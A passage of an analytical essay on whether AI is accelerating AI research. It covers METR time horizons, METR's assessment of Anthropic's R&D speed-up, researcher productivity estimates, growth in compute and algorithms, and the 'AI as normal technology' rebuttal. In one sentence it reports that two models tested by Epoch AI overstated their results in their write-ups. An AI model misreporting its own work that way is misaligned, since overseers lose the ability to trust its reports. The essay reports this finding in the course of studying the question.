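The horizons are less certain than their growth. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had timed better programmers on the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't check. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and AI would have improved faster than the chart shows.

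Acceleration also appeared in three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in April 2026, mostly in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding success, because computers can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

Work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tasks. Naam calculates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the curve above to these figures gives a horizon of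 about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October horizon is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but the doubling time of about five months is not much longer than METR's.

OpenAI's agents learned to finish more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. In the same fit, the length of task they complete 80 percent of the time is about 15 minutes in both months. This estimate is rough because it relies on two groups of tasks and extends the curve to much shorter ones, but it agrees with Naam's finding that the gap has widened at 80 percent reliability.

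The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It uses real freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures how often people judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best AI scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for two slightly older models. This is good evidence that the recent gains extend beyond tasks a computer can mark. But it is weak evidence about the shape of the growth, because a score that rose more than 16-fold in thirteen months can rise at most another 2.4-fold before reaching 100 percent.

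The most striking single result is in mathematics, where Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The result makes it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. But a program can check a proof at little cost, while testing a new way of training AI may take weeks of expensive experiments.

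### Two years of progress in one

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure self-reinforcing progress in AI. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing use, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

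The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. This result depends on three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. This may be why METR's time horizons, which cover public models, show no recent speed-up.

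Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The lower figure is a reason for caution. METR warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the doubling would be a return to normal.

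"Twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year. As with chess ratings, points near the top may represent smaller improvements than points near the bottom, in which case the speed-up is overstated. METR says the error could also run the other way, because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

For claim 4, the cause of the speed-up matters more than its exact size. METR is confident that the cause wasn't faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't be why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old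 pace without AI. The multiplier *m* is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the reasoning behind this figure. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That reason is plausible, but the published scores are mainly evidence that progress sped up, so readers have to trust METR's account of the causes. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

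Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the threshold it had set, roughly two years of progress in one year because of AI. METR differed on this point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and the company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as each person does. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) shows that a large gain for individuals isn't absurd. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR but did not work on this assessment.

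Cotra treats AI capability as the product of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing as before, total growth can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Better algorithms, in turn, require both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the pace of discovery is proportional to

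(research labour)^0.5 × (computing power for experiments)^0.5

then tripling the pace with the same computers takes 3², or 9, times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The result is close to the employees' estimate, but it depends on the exponents. With exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for experiments, the researchers would need to be only 4.8 times as productive. Cotra's calculation is more useful for showing that a huge gain in individual productivity can produce a much smaller gain in progress, as in the bottleneck arguments above.

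Kwa (2026) instead starts from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa finds that if each line is as useful as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption that each line is as useful is doubtful because AI can easily use more lines than a person would to do the same job.

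A multiplier of 1.7 still doesn't establish an intelligence explosion. If *m* rose once and now stays constant, Anthropic will progress at a new steady rate, producing another two-piece exponential. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year only because it assumes that each improvement in AI raises *m* further. METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent this in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion. One year of data after the break is too little to show whether *m* rose once or is still rising.

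### When AI works without people

At Anthropic, AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Good's loop requires machines that can do the research themselves, and AI has done much worse in tests of that than it has as an assistant.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved by inventing a better training method. Neither model had been exposed to the solution. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had been exposed to the human method, so their results provide little evidence about whether AI can invent such methods.

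*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers had not been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. METR found a similar weakness in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

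These studies are small, and models have improved since the first two. But they all suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether a result is sound. This fits OpenAI's internal data, in which agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

The findings are also compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic. If people choose the experiments and AI does most of the remaining work, research can go much faster even though AI would fail alone, but the gain is limited by how quickly people can make those choices. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes agents building and training their own successors as a future stage and gives no date for it.

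### Chips, algorithms and money

AI can improve quickly without any feedback if companies spend more on it each year. Epoch AI's studies make it possible to estimate how much of the growth up to 2024 came from spending and how much from other sources. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

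Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so the two can be multiplied to give "effective compute". The table uses 4.5-fold yearly growth in computing power and the 2.1-year doubling time given earlier for the price-performance of machine-learning chips. Because the factors multiply, each share is a share of the logarithm of total growth.

| Source | Growth per year | Share of growth |
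|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 2.8 times | 41% |
| Greater spending | 2.4 times | 34% |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 13% |
| Remainder | 1.3 times | 12% |
| Effective compute | 12.7 times | 100% |

The remainder includes shorter number formats, fuller use of each chip, and mismatches between studies of different models and years. The algorithm figure is the least certain, because Ho and colleagues' margin of error runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts algorithms' share between 28 and 53 percent. Even so, cheaper chips, the trend on which Kurzweil based his forecasts, contributed much less than algorithms or spending.

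Spending can't keep growing at this rate, because it can't exceed what the economy produces. The five largest American technology companies were expected to invest about $760 billion in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach $49 trillion in 2032, more than the annual output of the United States. Based on the figures in the table, once spending grows no faster than the economy, effective compute will grow about fivefold a year instead of nearly 13-fold.

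Knowledge has no such ceiling. A company that wants twice as much computing power has to buy twice as many chips, but once it finds an algorithm that halves the work, it can use it on every chip it owns at almost no extra cost. Researchers can also build on each discovery to make the next. Ideas may still get harder to find, and each task must require some minimum amount of computing, but the size of the economy doesn't determine when growth in knowledge has to stop.

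In practice, algorithmic progress is hard to separate from spending on large models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the gains they could explain came from a design change that helps large models far more than small ones. Without the spending on large models, much of that progress would not have appeared.

Research assistance from AI is expensive too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. Some of the progress that seems to come from machines improving machines therefore comes from spending more on research.

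Companies will also reach a limit, and sooner, on how much they can gain by reallocating their computing budgets. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which began with a small share of those budgets. Raising that share from 1 to 50 percent would give reinforcement learning 50 times as much computing power even if the total budget didn't change, but an increase of that size couldn't be repeated. The post therefore forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no large slowdown yet.

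Advocates can reply that AI will pay for its own growth, because more revenue buys more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But he also noted that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Total revenue therefore grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, just as total communication grew faster when the Internet overtook the telephone. Fortune reported that by the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was growing 47 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

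What happens when spending levels off depends on how much research needs experiments. In the diminishing-returns model described earlier, growth is faster than exponential if machines supply the research labour and *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is below 1. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, and the supply of chips stops growing, the equation becomes

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*^(1.5 − *β*)

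and growth is faster than exponential only if *β* is below 0.5. A limit on spending therefore makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. For chip density *β* was about 0.19, but nobody has a reliable figure for AI algorithms.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most influential case against an intelligence explosion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will take decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the Internet.

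"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages. A model that reads medical scans perfectly still needs clinical trials, approval, insurance and hospitals willing to reorganise their work. Much of the knowledge AI would need also comes only from use. Self-driving cars took many years to improve because each advance depended on data from real roads, which companies could not safely gather any faster.

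Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings much more power. They predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance or other people's resistance, rather than a lack of intelligence, limits performance in such tasks.

This argument is consistent with every number in METR's reports. Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the economy could still change slowly. The productivity figures for 2025 and 2026 look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Hanania, who shares their view, says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people on his side look at market indicators, while their opponents listen to people in the industry. One of his critics answered that METR's horizons and similar measures are growing exponentially,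 and that extrapolating them suggests very little time is left. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because slow adoption is evidence against claim 3 and rapid gains in capability are evidence about claim 4.

The best reply is that slow adoption in places such as hospitals could stop AI self-improvement only by reducing the revenue that pays for chips. Self-improvement happens inside a few companies whose researchers take up new tools within weeks and do nearly all their work on computers. If it produced machines far more capable than people, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to what they could do.

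In a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that an AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The AI Futures Project members agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until then. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is near.

In his most recent comments, on METR's November update, Kapoor welcomed its more creative tests, was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended tasks, and called for much more work of this kind. His side's case now depends heavily on that weakness. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If judgment improves only through slow experience, people will continue to set the pace of AI research. The rise in the Remote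 Labor Index is a reason not to rely too much on this argument. Its projects also have no answer that a computer can check, yet AI went from failing almost all of them to completing two in five within about a year.
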